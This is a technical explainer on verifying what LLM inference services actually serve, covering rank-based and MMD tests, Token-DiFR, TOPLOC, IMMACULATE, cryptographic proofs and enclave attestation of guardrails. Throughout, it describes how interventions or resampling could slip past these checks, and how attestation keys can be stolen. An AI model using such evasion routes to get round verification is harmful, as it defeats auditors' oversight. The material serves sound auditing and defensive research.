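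The similarity count looks at each position separately, so it can miss differences in which tokens appear together. Suppose a model answers "A A" or "B B", and the service delivers "A B" or "B A", with each pair equally likely. Both have A in each position half of the time, so the MMD is zero, although the two never give the same answer.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request only one answer per prompt from the service and generate 100 from a trusted copy of the model. They score each answer by the average logarithm of the ranks the trusted copy gives its tokens. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100, so it should land in the top tenth about 10% of the time. Over 100 prompts, the positions should be spread evenly, and a standard statistical test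 measures the departure from that. The prompts come from real conversations, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise an audit and treat it differently.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the power over all shares:

| Change to the service | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
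| Llama 3.2 3B quantized to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B quantized to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B quantized to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The hidden prompts were easy to detect partly because they told the model to drop its usual restrictions, which changes answers drastically. A hidden request for slightly shorter answers would probably be much harder to detect. Results on detecting quantization vary widely between studies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD test's power stayed below 0.2 on smaller models and was often close to the 5% false-alarm rate.

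A clear positive result can have a trivial cause. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test detected a difference every time. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test's power fell to 0.21.

Both tests are also likely to miss interventions that affect few requests. Anthropic estimated that Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. An audit with 100 prompts drawn from ordinary traffic would have a 3% chance of including at least one affected request. Auditors could target the affected subject, but only if they already suspected which one it was.

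Auditors would also need reference answers for comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a trusted copy of Fable 5, so the best available reference is a set of earlier answers from the same service. Gao and colleagues suggest this comparison as a way to detect changes over time, but it can't reveal an intervention that was already in place when the auditor collected the first set.

### Why a detected change does not identify its cause

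Camargo's proof, outlined at the start, takes only one step. P(w) is the model's probability for token w, and Q(w) is any target distribution over tokens the model could produce. Adding log(Q(w) / P(w)) to each logit multiplies the token's weight by Q(w) / P(w), so the new weight is

P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w).

These weights already sum to 1, so the served distribution is exactly Q. A second provider whose model computes Q directly would serve the same distribution without intervening.

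For example, suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the provider wants 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It can get them by adding −0.69, −0.18 and 0.92 to the tokens' logits. The provider can repeat the calculation in every context, so the argument also applies to whole conversations.

The proof does not make an intervention and a different model equally likely explanations. If answers changed overnight and changed back a week later, few people would guess that the provider had trained two new models. But the cause could be a hidden prompt, a logit bias, a filter or a switch between existing models.

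More access can separate the two explanations. If both providers returned raw log-probabilities, the first provider's would give a probability of 0.2 for a token that appears half the time, while the second's would give 0.5. This test works only if the providers report the values accurately. With published weights, an auditor can calculate P independently and see that Q differs from it. Locating the intervention generally requires more, such as the serving code, the full prompt or measurements from inside the server.

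### Why an exact rerun fails

When a model's weights are published, outsiders can check an output by re-running the model on the same prompt, but the new text often differs from the original. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, run 1,000 times on one prompt with greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A common 16-bit number format, bf16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258.

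*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that change the numerical result, including the GPU type, the software version and how the work is divided among GPUs. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, the choice of parts can also depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and every later token then has a different context.

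Special software can make runs on fixed hardware repeat exactly. But an outsider rarely has the provider's hardware and software, so a practical check has to tolerate small numerical differences.

### How Token-DiFR checks sampled text

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR, which checks whether each delivered token is the one the declared model, settings and random seed should have produced. It works with ordinary text from vLLM, without changes to the serving engine.

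vLLM chooses tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. It draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies each number by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly its softmax probability. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that other software, such as Ollama, instead uses a single random number between 0 and 1, as in the method described at the start.

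The table shows one possible draw for the customer-service model at a temperature of 1:

| | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Random number | 0.20 | 1.60 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.70 | 2.95 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

The system escalates the case. Anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can regenerate the second row.

To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the whole delivered text into a trusted copy of the model in one forward pass. This gives the logits at every position, each based on the tokens the service delivered, so one mismatch does not affect the rest of the comparison. This pass can process three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation.

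The verifier then regenerates the random numbers, adds them to the logits and gives each delivered token a score:

score = highest total − delivered token's total

The score is zero if the service delivered "escalate", 0.25 if it delivered "look up order", and 3.45 if it delivered "deny". Rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, so it tends to cause small scores. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have excluded the delivered token, the score is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum.

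One token carries little information, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be correct. In most of the correct runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The match rate was 95% to 100% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose results varied more between machines and software. With the wrong seed, the match rate fell to 76% to 85% across the three models tested.

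The next table reports the area under the curve (AUC) for Qwen3-30B-A3B. AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered service scores higher than one from a correct service, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The KV cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, here at 8-bit precision.

| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
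|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about a page of text. A change in sampling temperature was hard to detect when the correct runs came from several kinds of hardware, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software.

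Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services running the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's and Silicon Flow's scores were consistent with their advertised precision, but the other three services' scores diverged more. The researchers examined two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, by hand and found that both used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

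A check at temperature zero misses most soft reweighting, because it detects a logit change only when the change alters which token ranks first. A provider could also treat temperature-zero requests differently from normal traffic.

### What an undeclared intervention would do to the score

Karvonen and colleagues did not test masks, logit biases or edited text, and they list constrained decoding among the procedures they left out. But the effect of changing the logits follows from the definition of the score.

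Suppose the service uses the agreed seed at a temperature of 1 but secretly adds an amount b(v) to the logit z(v) of each token. If p is the declared distribution and q the altered one, the average score at that step is

log Σ exp(z(v)) − log Σ exp(z(v) + b(v)) + Σ q(v) b(v) = KL(q‖p).

With Gumbel noise, the highest total is on average the logarithm of the summed exponentials plus a constant. This gives the first two terms, and the constant cancels here. The third term removes the secret amount from the chosen token's total, because the verifier does not add it. The result does not account for rounding, top-k, top-p or the cap on large scores.

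So the average score is the same KL divergence that measures how far an intervention moves the distribution. For a mask, it is −log Z, where Z is the retained mass. The service's choice differs from the verifier's whenever the verifier picks a forbidden token, which happens with probability 1 − Z. Forbidding "look up order" gives an average score of 1.01 and a mismatch 64% of the time. A mask that keeps 95% of the probability at every step would average 0.05, about the same as 4-bit quantization did in the experiments. The mask and the quantization might still take different numbers of tokens to detect, because their scores are spread differently.

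Small biases are much harder to find. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2 gives an average score of 0.11 and a mismatch about 20% of the time. Adding only 0.1 gives an average score of 0.0008 and a mismatch 1.6% of the time. The average over a whole text would be even lower, because at most steps the favoured token has almost no chance of being chosen.

The experiment closest to an undeclared mask used a top-p of 0.85 instead of the declared 0.95, which excludes some less likely tokens that the declared setting would allow. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from about zero to 0.03, and the match rate fell from 99% to 97%. In another test, a simulated bug ignored the model's logits 1% of the time and picked at random from its top two tokens. Averaging the scores missed this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the correct runs came from several machines. Counting only very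 large scores detected it within 10,000 tokens.

Guardrails that change finished text would leave other patterns:

| Undeclared change | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal replaces the answer | Very high scores at first, then lower ones as the wording becomes predictable |
| Edit with the same number of tokens | High scores at the edit, and some later ones because the context has changed |
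| Edit with a different number of tokens | High scores at the edit, then mismatches as if the seed were wrong |
| Second model writes the answer | Many mismatches throughout |
| Stream cut off partway | Low scores throughout |

The sampler uses a new set of random numbers at every step, so an edit that changes the number of tokens affects the check of every token after it. If "[NUMBER]" is two tokens shorter than the card number it replaced, the verifier will compare all later tokens with the wrong random numbers. A cut-off answer contains only tokens that the model sampled, so the verifier has to compute the next token as well to detect the cut. If that token is not the end-of-text token and the answer has not reached its length limit, something else stopped the answer.

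Re-running the model may not reveal resampling. If the provider discards one answer, generates another with a new seed and reports only the new seed, the delivered text will pass the check. Customers can prevent this by choosing the seed themselves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers offer this option, which vLLM already supports.

If the provider declares an intervention, the verifier can include it in the re-run. For example, if the provider supplies the grammar, the verifier can apply the same mask before comparing totals, and the mismatches should disappear. The verifier also needs the whole context, including any hidden system prompt and retrieved documents, because an unaltered answer would look wrong without it.

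Detecting rare interventions still requires large samples. If a filter changes 0.05% of answers, an auditor has to check about 6,000 random answers for a 95% chance of including at least one that the filter changed.

### What activation fingerprints establish

Some methods compare the model's internal values, called activations, instead of its choice of tokens. TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, records the 128 largest activations from the final hidden layer after every 32 new tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. It stores their positions and values in 258 bytes, as the coefficients of a polynomial. Storing all the final-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

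With TOPLOC, the verifier runs the model over the finished text in one pass and checks whether its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses minor changes such as quantization.

Activation-DiFR uses a shared random matrix to compress thousands of activations into a few numbers. This compression approximately preserves the distance between two sets of activations, so the verifier can compare the compressed versions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy. Neither method requires a shared seed.

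With both methods, a valid fingerprint shows that the text and the activations are consistent with the declared model, but not that the model sampled the text. A provider can take any text, even one written by a person, run the model over it and record the resulting activations, and the fingerprint will be valid.

An undeclared mask or logit bias would pass a fingerprint check, because both act after the final hidden layer. A rewritten answer would also pass if the provider calculated the fingerprint after the rewrite. These methods are better suited to finding hidden prompts, activation steering and changes of model, all of which affect the activations.

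*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on text generated by computers that the developers did not control. Validators checked random batches of this text up to 100 times faster than the computers could generate them. The developers rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. They also added separate checks on sampling and on the data, since TOPLOC covers only the computation.

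### Random audits of a secret model

IMMACULATE (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) allows an auditor to check a model without seeing its weights. The provider first publishes the hash of a full-precision version of the model. With every answer, it sends the hash of a record of the logits used to choose each token. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider has already committed to the record.

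The provider then recalculates the logits with the full-precision model, inside protected hardware or with a cryptographic proof. The auditor learns three things:

- whether the recorded logits lead to the chosen tokens
- whether those tokens produce the delivered text and the reported token count
- how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision ones

The weights and the logits themselves stay secret.

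Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. For Llama 3 70B in normal 16-bit use, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B replaced the model. With a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, a single audit detected 8-bit arithmetic 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time.

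Such low rates can be enough because the provider does not know which requests an auditor will pick. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of one of those requests has a 1% chance of detecting the cheating, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, but the provider has to produce very few of them. Recording and hashing the data for every answer slowed the service by 1% or less.

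The record can store only which tokens ranked highest, such as the top 20, instead of all the logits. This reduces its size to about 1 KB per token, compared with 256 KB for a full set of 128,000 logits. The list would not show a bias that changed the probabilities of the top 20 tokens without changing which tokens were in it.

IMMACULATE is designed to catch providers that cut costs or overcharge, and it is less suited to detecting policy interventions. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If an intervention affects 0.03% of requests and auditing an affected request has a 1% chance of revealing it, an auditor would need about a million audits to detect the intervention. Even if auditing an affected request always revealed it, the auditor would need about 10,000.

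A provider could also pass every audit with an undisclosed mask in its sampler, as long as the mask was there when it published the hash. The hash covers the sampling procedure and the weights but reveals neither. The proofs show only that the provider kept to what it had committed to, so someone still has to inspect the sampler.

### The cost of cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation produced a certain result, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. In principle, a provider could prove that the model matching a published hash produced a particular answer, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the provider or its hardware.

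Generating proofs for large models has been prohibitively slow. One system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds for one stage and 803 seconds for another for a single pass through Llama 2 13B. Ong and colleagues extrapolate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the first stage and 18 days for the second. This estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, and a single proof over the finished text might take less time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a later system, from 2025, that took about 2,646 seconds per token for the smaller Llama 2 7B.

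*Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) describes a method that reduces the work by proving only part of the computation. The provider first commits to the numbers that pass between the model's layers, then proves a sample of layers chosen under a policy that the verifier controls. If the verifier is still suspicious, it can demand proofs of the remaining layers from the same commitments. The researchers completed a sampled proof for Llama 2 70B on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. Proving twelve requests in one proof took 6.5 times less time than proving them separately.

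Proving only a few layers saves work but does not authenticate the whole answer, and the paper does not claim that its implementation is zero-knowledge. The system also uses a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. This version's most likely token matched the standard model's at about 85% of the 334,705 positions tested. A provider using this method would therefore be proving that it ran a noticeably different model from the one it normally serves.

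### Who can run the checks when the weights are secret

| Method | What the checker needs | Who can use it on a secret model |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and rank-based tests | Answers from the service and a reference | Anyone with earlier answers for the MMD test; the rank-based test also needs the model |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full context, settings and seed | The provider, or an auditor with access |
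| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights, full context and fingerprints | The provider, or an auditor with access |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments and proofs from the provider | An outside auditor, if the provider cooperates |
| Cryptographic proofs | Commitments and proofs from the provider | Anyone, if the provider cooperates and can afford it |

Ordinary users of Claude or GPT models can therefore do little more than compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. A regulator could require a provider to give an auditor the weights, or to let the auditor run Token-DiFR on the provider's premises. The auditor would also need to confirm that the public service uses the same weights. It would be good evidence if the service and the audited weights gave matching answers with the same seed, because a different model would rarely produce the same tokens for long.

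Providers have reasons to run the checks themselves. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server, with its own hardware and software, that re-runs a sample of a provider's traffic. They designed it to detect stolen data hidden in answers, but it would also detect bugs. It should catch errors like Anthropic's 2025 sampling fault, which dropped the most probable token. Customers would still learn the results only from the provider.

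## Proving that a declared guardrail ran

Checking an output by re-running the model requires its weights, which most commercial providers keep secret. Some processors can instead sign a statement identifying the program that handled an answer, so a user can confirm that a particular guardrail ran without seeing the rest of the system. The statement covers only what happens inside a protected part of the machine, and in the best-documented test of this approach, the language models ran outside that part.

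### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Even someone who controls the operating system cannot read or change the program and data inside it. Amazon's cloud offers a version called Nitro Enclaves, and "enclave" is a common name for TEEs in general. Remote attestation is a procedure for proving to someone elsewhere which program a TEE is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it as follows:

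1. A developer loads a program into the enclave. The platform computes a hash of the program, called the measurement, m.
2. The program receives a request x and produces a response r. It can also use secret inputs, which do not affect m.
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and passes it to the platform.
4. The platform returns an attestation document that contains m and d, signed with a key the developer cannot reach.
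5. The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificates, compares m with the measurement of the public source code, and recomputes d from the request they sent and the response they received.

Suppose a bank publishes the code of a filter that removes card numbers, and a customer receives "Card [NUMBER] was charged". m would not match if the bank had altered the filter, and d would not match if someone had changed "charged" to "declined" after the filter ran.

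The platform signs whatever d the program supplies, so the user can rely on d only if the public code shows that the program hashes the request and response it handled. Someone must also be able to rebuild the program from its source and get the same m. If both conditions are met, attestation is stronger evidence than a published hash, because the platform computes m from the program it loads.

### Testing Proof-of-Guardrail

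Jin and colleagues published Proof-of-Guardrail in March 2026. The system is meant to let developers prove that their AI agent has a guardrail without revealing the agent's prompts. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. The private agent then enters the enclave as a secret input and can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which checks inputs, tool calls and outputs.

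The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro enclave with GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 judged whether text from a set of chatbot conversations was safe, and a tool called Loki checked factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering the same prompts | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
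| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Answering the fact-check prompts | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because times varied a good deal between requests, with a standard deviation of 1.66 seconds for the 2.83-second average.

The enclave's server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its whole operating system and software in memory. Over a month, the enclave's server would cost about $140 and the ordinary one about $8, excluding the cost of the language models.

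Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time, as it should with a sound hash and signature. These trials mainly confirm that the researchers implemented the procedure correctly. In them, the researchers did not try to make the agent bypass the guardrail from inside the enclave.

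The version the researchers put on Telegram proves less than the full scheme because its hash covers the response but not the request. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The document proves that the wrapper handled this advice, but not which question the advice answered.

Even the full scheme does not count attempts. A developer could run the agent ten times on one question, pick a favorite answer, and deliver it with a valid document. This resampling cannot be detected unless the measured program also limits or records the attempts.

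### Unsafe answers with valid proofs

A guardrail can run exactly as declared and still make mistakes. In the same study, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Of the text it passed as safe, 13% was unsafe, and the system could have produced a valid proof for all of it. Loki caught 81% of the false claims, but 29% of the claims it marked as false were true.

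These figures describe two guardrails on two datasets, and a better classifier would narrow the gap. Attestation cannot improve a classifier, but it could make a weak one look more trustworthy than it is. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of guardrail execution as proof of safety. They suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good practice.

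### What happened outside the enclave

GPT-5.1 ran on outside servers, which the wrapper reached through an API. Llama Guard 3 also ran outside, through OpenRouter's API. The enclave therefore measured only the code that called the guardrail model and acted on its verdict. The hardware provided no evidence that the intended version of Llama Guard produced that verdict.

The wrapper can check the certificate of the service it contacts, which is good evidence that the request went to the right company. But the attestation document would be just as valid if the company had added a hidden prompt, masked tokens, biased logits, switched models or filtered the answer.

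Proof that one guardrail ran also does not rule out others. For example, attesting Claude Fable 5's visible classifiers would not have revealed its original hidden safeguard. Ruling out undeclared interventions requires measuring everything between the user's request and the delivered text, including the model server.

### Bringing the model server inside

A large model needs a GPU or similar accelerator, so the protected area has to include the accelerator as well as the main processor. Nvidia's H100 and later chips support this. The server's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that can hold a whole operating system, and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

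The GPU needs its own attestation because the machine's owner controls which device the virtual machine gets. According to *PAL\*M* (2026), the H100 measures its firmware and configuration, including whether its protected mode is on, and the virtual machine has to obtain a signed report of these measurements before relying on the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes software that places the GPU's report in a free field of the processor's attestation document, so that the processor signs both together.

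Neither report necessarily identifies the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a generic loader that can run many models, with the weights kept encrypted outside the enclave. The loader sends its attestation document to a key server. If the loader's measurement is on the approved list, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it. This protects the weights, but the loader's measurement is the same whichever model it loads. To show the user which model answered, the loader must also hash the weights and include the hash in what the hardware signs.

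A measurement at launch can cover the serving code and its startup configuration, but not decoding settings that arrive with a request, such as a logit bias or a grammar. The measured program has to add those settings to the signed hash, or the proof will not show whether an answer was generated with a logit bias.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, put nearly everything inside. Their system lets regulators observe AI agents in a test environment before release. The agent, the model that plans its actions, a third model that judges compliance with privacy law, and the program that enforces the verdicts all run on an Intel TEE and an H100. KNOX records each action and verdict in a chain:

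c_i = Hash(c_(i−1), i, h_i)

Here h_i is the hash of entry i, and c_i is the chain's value after that entry. Deleting or moving a blocked action changes every later value, so one hardware signature on the result covers the whole run. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. A regulator could use the chain to calculate how often the system blocked the agent, but a company could still discard an entire run and submit another.

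For each task, KNOX's planner works out which operating-system functions the agent may use, and the chain records this list as the declared policy. Filters enforce the list, but the hardware's launch measurement does not cover them, so Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation alone cannot verify that the system installed them. They propose adding the filters to a later measurement. The privacy-law judge is a language model, so its accuracy, like Llama Guard's, must be tested because the hardware cannot prove it.

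Speed is no longer a strong objection to running the model in protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that protected mode reduced the H100's throughput by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported losses on the newer B200 of about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard set-ups.

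The big slowdowns came from communication. Each instruction the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a simulated decoding step with 181 such instructions, this raised the total from 2,644 microseconds to 6,358. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one, the step took 2,589 microseconds, 4% more than the same method took without protection. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured speed but not security. They left out the time for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

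Companies already sell inference of this kind. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which the customer's software checks the attestation and refuses to connect if the code is unexpected. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). These services are mainly meant to keep prompts private. A service could keep prompts fully private and still mask tokens or rewrite answers inside the enclave, so customers would need to check what the measured code does to the output as well as where it sends their data.

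### An attested router and an attested evaluator

Many requests pass through an API router, a service that forwards them to different model companies and can read or alter everything it forwards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that runs the forwarding step in a Nitro enclave. AEGIS proves that the router changed nothing, unlike Proof-of-Guardrail, which proves that an intermediary applied a check.

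AEGIS also runs its check before the prompt is sent, whereas with Proof-of-Guardrail the user checks the document after receiving an answer. A small program on the user's computer first sends the AEGIS enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation document containing its measurement, that number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection. The number rules out an old document, and the hash ties the document to this connection. The program sends the prompt only if everything matches.

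The enclave then relays the request and the answer byte for byte. Its core is 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to review. Xie and colleagues also used a broader count to compare AEGIS, at 1,236 lines, with its nearest open-source equivalent, at 10,434. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, including 2.0 from the enclave. Proof-of-Guardrail, which ran a whole agent inside the same kind of enclave, had far longer delays.

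Xie and colleagues assume that the model company is honest, and AEGIS does not attest the company's servers. If the company has masked tokens or replaced the answer, AEGIS will pass on the result without changing it. An auditor can still use AEGIS to rule out the router as the source of a change.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) covers a case in which the policy has to stay secret. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants could see the model and the scoring rubric, they could tailor their applications to the model instead of proposing good research. But a rejected applicant should be able to find out whether the agency used the approved rubric.

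Under the April 2026 design, the agency signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and enters it in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. The model then runs in a TEE, which signs a bundle for each application. An auditor can use the bundle to check five things:

- The hardware's signature is valid.
- The measurement matches the manifest.
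- The evaluation has not changed since the model wrote it.
- The application file is the one the applicant submitted.
- The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is earlier than the dispute.

Before the model reads an application, software outside the TEE removes hidden text and other possible attempts to instruct the model. The bundle contains a hash of the original file and a hash of the cleaned text. An auditor cannot tell from the hashes alone whether the cleaning also removed a legitimate paragraph, so the auditor needs the original file and the cleaning program to repeat the step. Bicakci does not report a working system or any measurements.

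| System | What runs in the TEE | What the signature can establish | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail code and a private agent | This code handled this response | Both language models |
| AEGIS | A relay | The router changed nothing | Everything the model company does |
| Grant evaluator | A secret model and rubric | The approved versions produced this evaluation | Cleaning of the application |
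| KNOX | Agent, judge and enforcement program | Each action received the recorded verdict | Direct proof that the system-call filters were in place |

### When the hardware or the measured code fails

All of these proofs depend on the signing key staying secret. SecurityWeek reports that university researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret from one older generation of AMD chips using only software, without physical access. Someone with a stolen key could sign a document stating that a guardrail ran when it did not. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether an authorised party or an attacker holds the key.

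Security analyses often exclude physical attacks, as those of KNOX and AEGIS do. That is reasonable when the customer is worried about a remote intruder, but it is a weaker assumption when the provider being checked owns the machines. A provider could address this by renting machines from a separate cloud company. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, for example, Amazon controlled the hardware and the signing key, so a dishonest developer would have needed Amazon's help.

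That separation is harder to maintain for a company that builds its own accelerators. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), AMD says its processors host Google's TPU 8tx, the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. If Google used this system to attest its Gemini models, it would be both the provider being checked and the maker of part of the hardware.

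The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, finds that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but that it makes attacks harder and is worth having as one layer of defence. For audits, re-running a sample of attested answers would be a sensible second layer. A provider that forged its attestations would then also have to make the text match the declared model and settings.

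Flaws in the measured program are the more immediate problem. Xie and colleagues write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity." Miller describes breaches at two companies that sell attested inference, both disclosed in November 2026. At one, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked correctly, but attackers exploited a flaw in the serving software inside the TEE.

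Public code had not prevented this. A company that reviewed the second provider's releases had noted one of the weaknesses in August but missed the two that completed the attack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies share. Four volunteer reviews, including one of Miller's, also missed a separate flaw in another service's encryption.

A measured program is easier to check if it is small. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a minimal copy of their relay and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Jin and colleagues recommend restricting the private agent to text such as prompts, because executable code inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. A model server must be much larger than a relay, so it will depend more on outside review. Cohere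 plans to publish its full serving software for such review, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

### Guardrails that have to stay secret

Proof-of-Guardrail requires the guardrail's code to be public so that users know what the measurement stands for. A dishonest developer can study the same code to find harmful answers that the guardrail passes. Providers such as Anthropic keep their classifiers secret so that attackers cannot practise on them.

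The method for protecting model weights would work for a classifier too. The enclave would run a public loader, obtain the key to an encrypted classifier, and include the classifier's hash in the signed document. Users could then confirm that the same classifier checked every answer, and an auditor with access could confirm that the hash matches the classifier they examined. The public loader would have to be simple enough for people to verify that it acts on the classifier's output.

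Users would be relying on the auditor's judgement of the contents, so it matters who approves the hashes. Bicakci notes that an agency that maintains its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and prefers an independent custodian. The custodian would have to approve a new hash after every retraining, and providers can change their classifiers often, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If approval took a month, the provider would have to delay an urgent fix or run a version that nobody outside had examined. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems with such guardrails.

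## What an audit record would need to contain

Attestation can show which program handled an answer, but an auditor also needs to know what that program did to the answer. In 2026, researchers published several formats for recording this, but none of them covers every kind of intervention.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four things a claim about an AI system must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our assistant protects phone numbers" specifies none of these. "In March, the assistant removed every phone number from its answers, as version 3 of the policy requires" specifies the first two, but it still has to name the records and the rule.

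One authenticated exception contradicts such a claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence about every answer in the period. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

To check a single answer, an auditor needs to know which model and policy applied, what the provider changed, by how much and on what grounds, and whether the user was told.

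### Fields for each intervention

The answer to the question about the model and policy is usually the same for thousands of responses, so the provider can store it once, in a manifest that lists the hashes of the weights, hidden prompt, serving code and policies. Each record then needs only the hash of the manifest in force. The other fields depend on the intervention:

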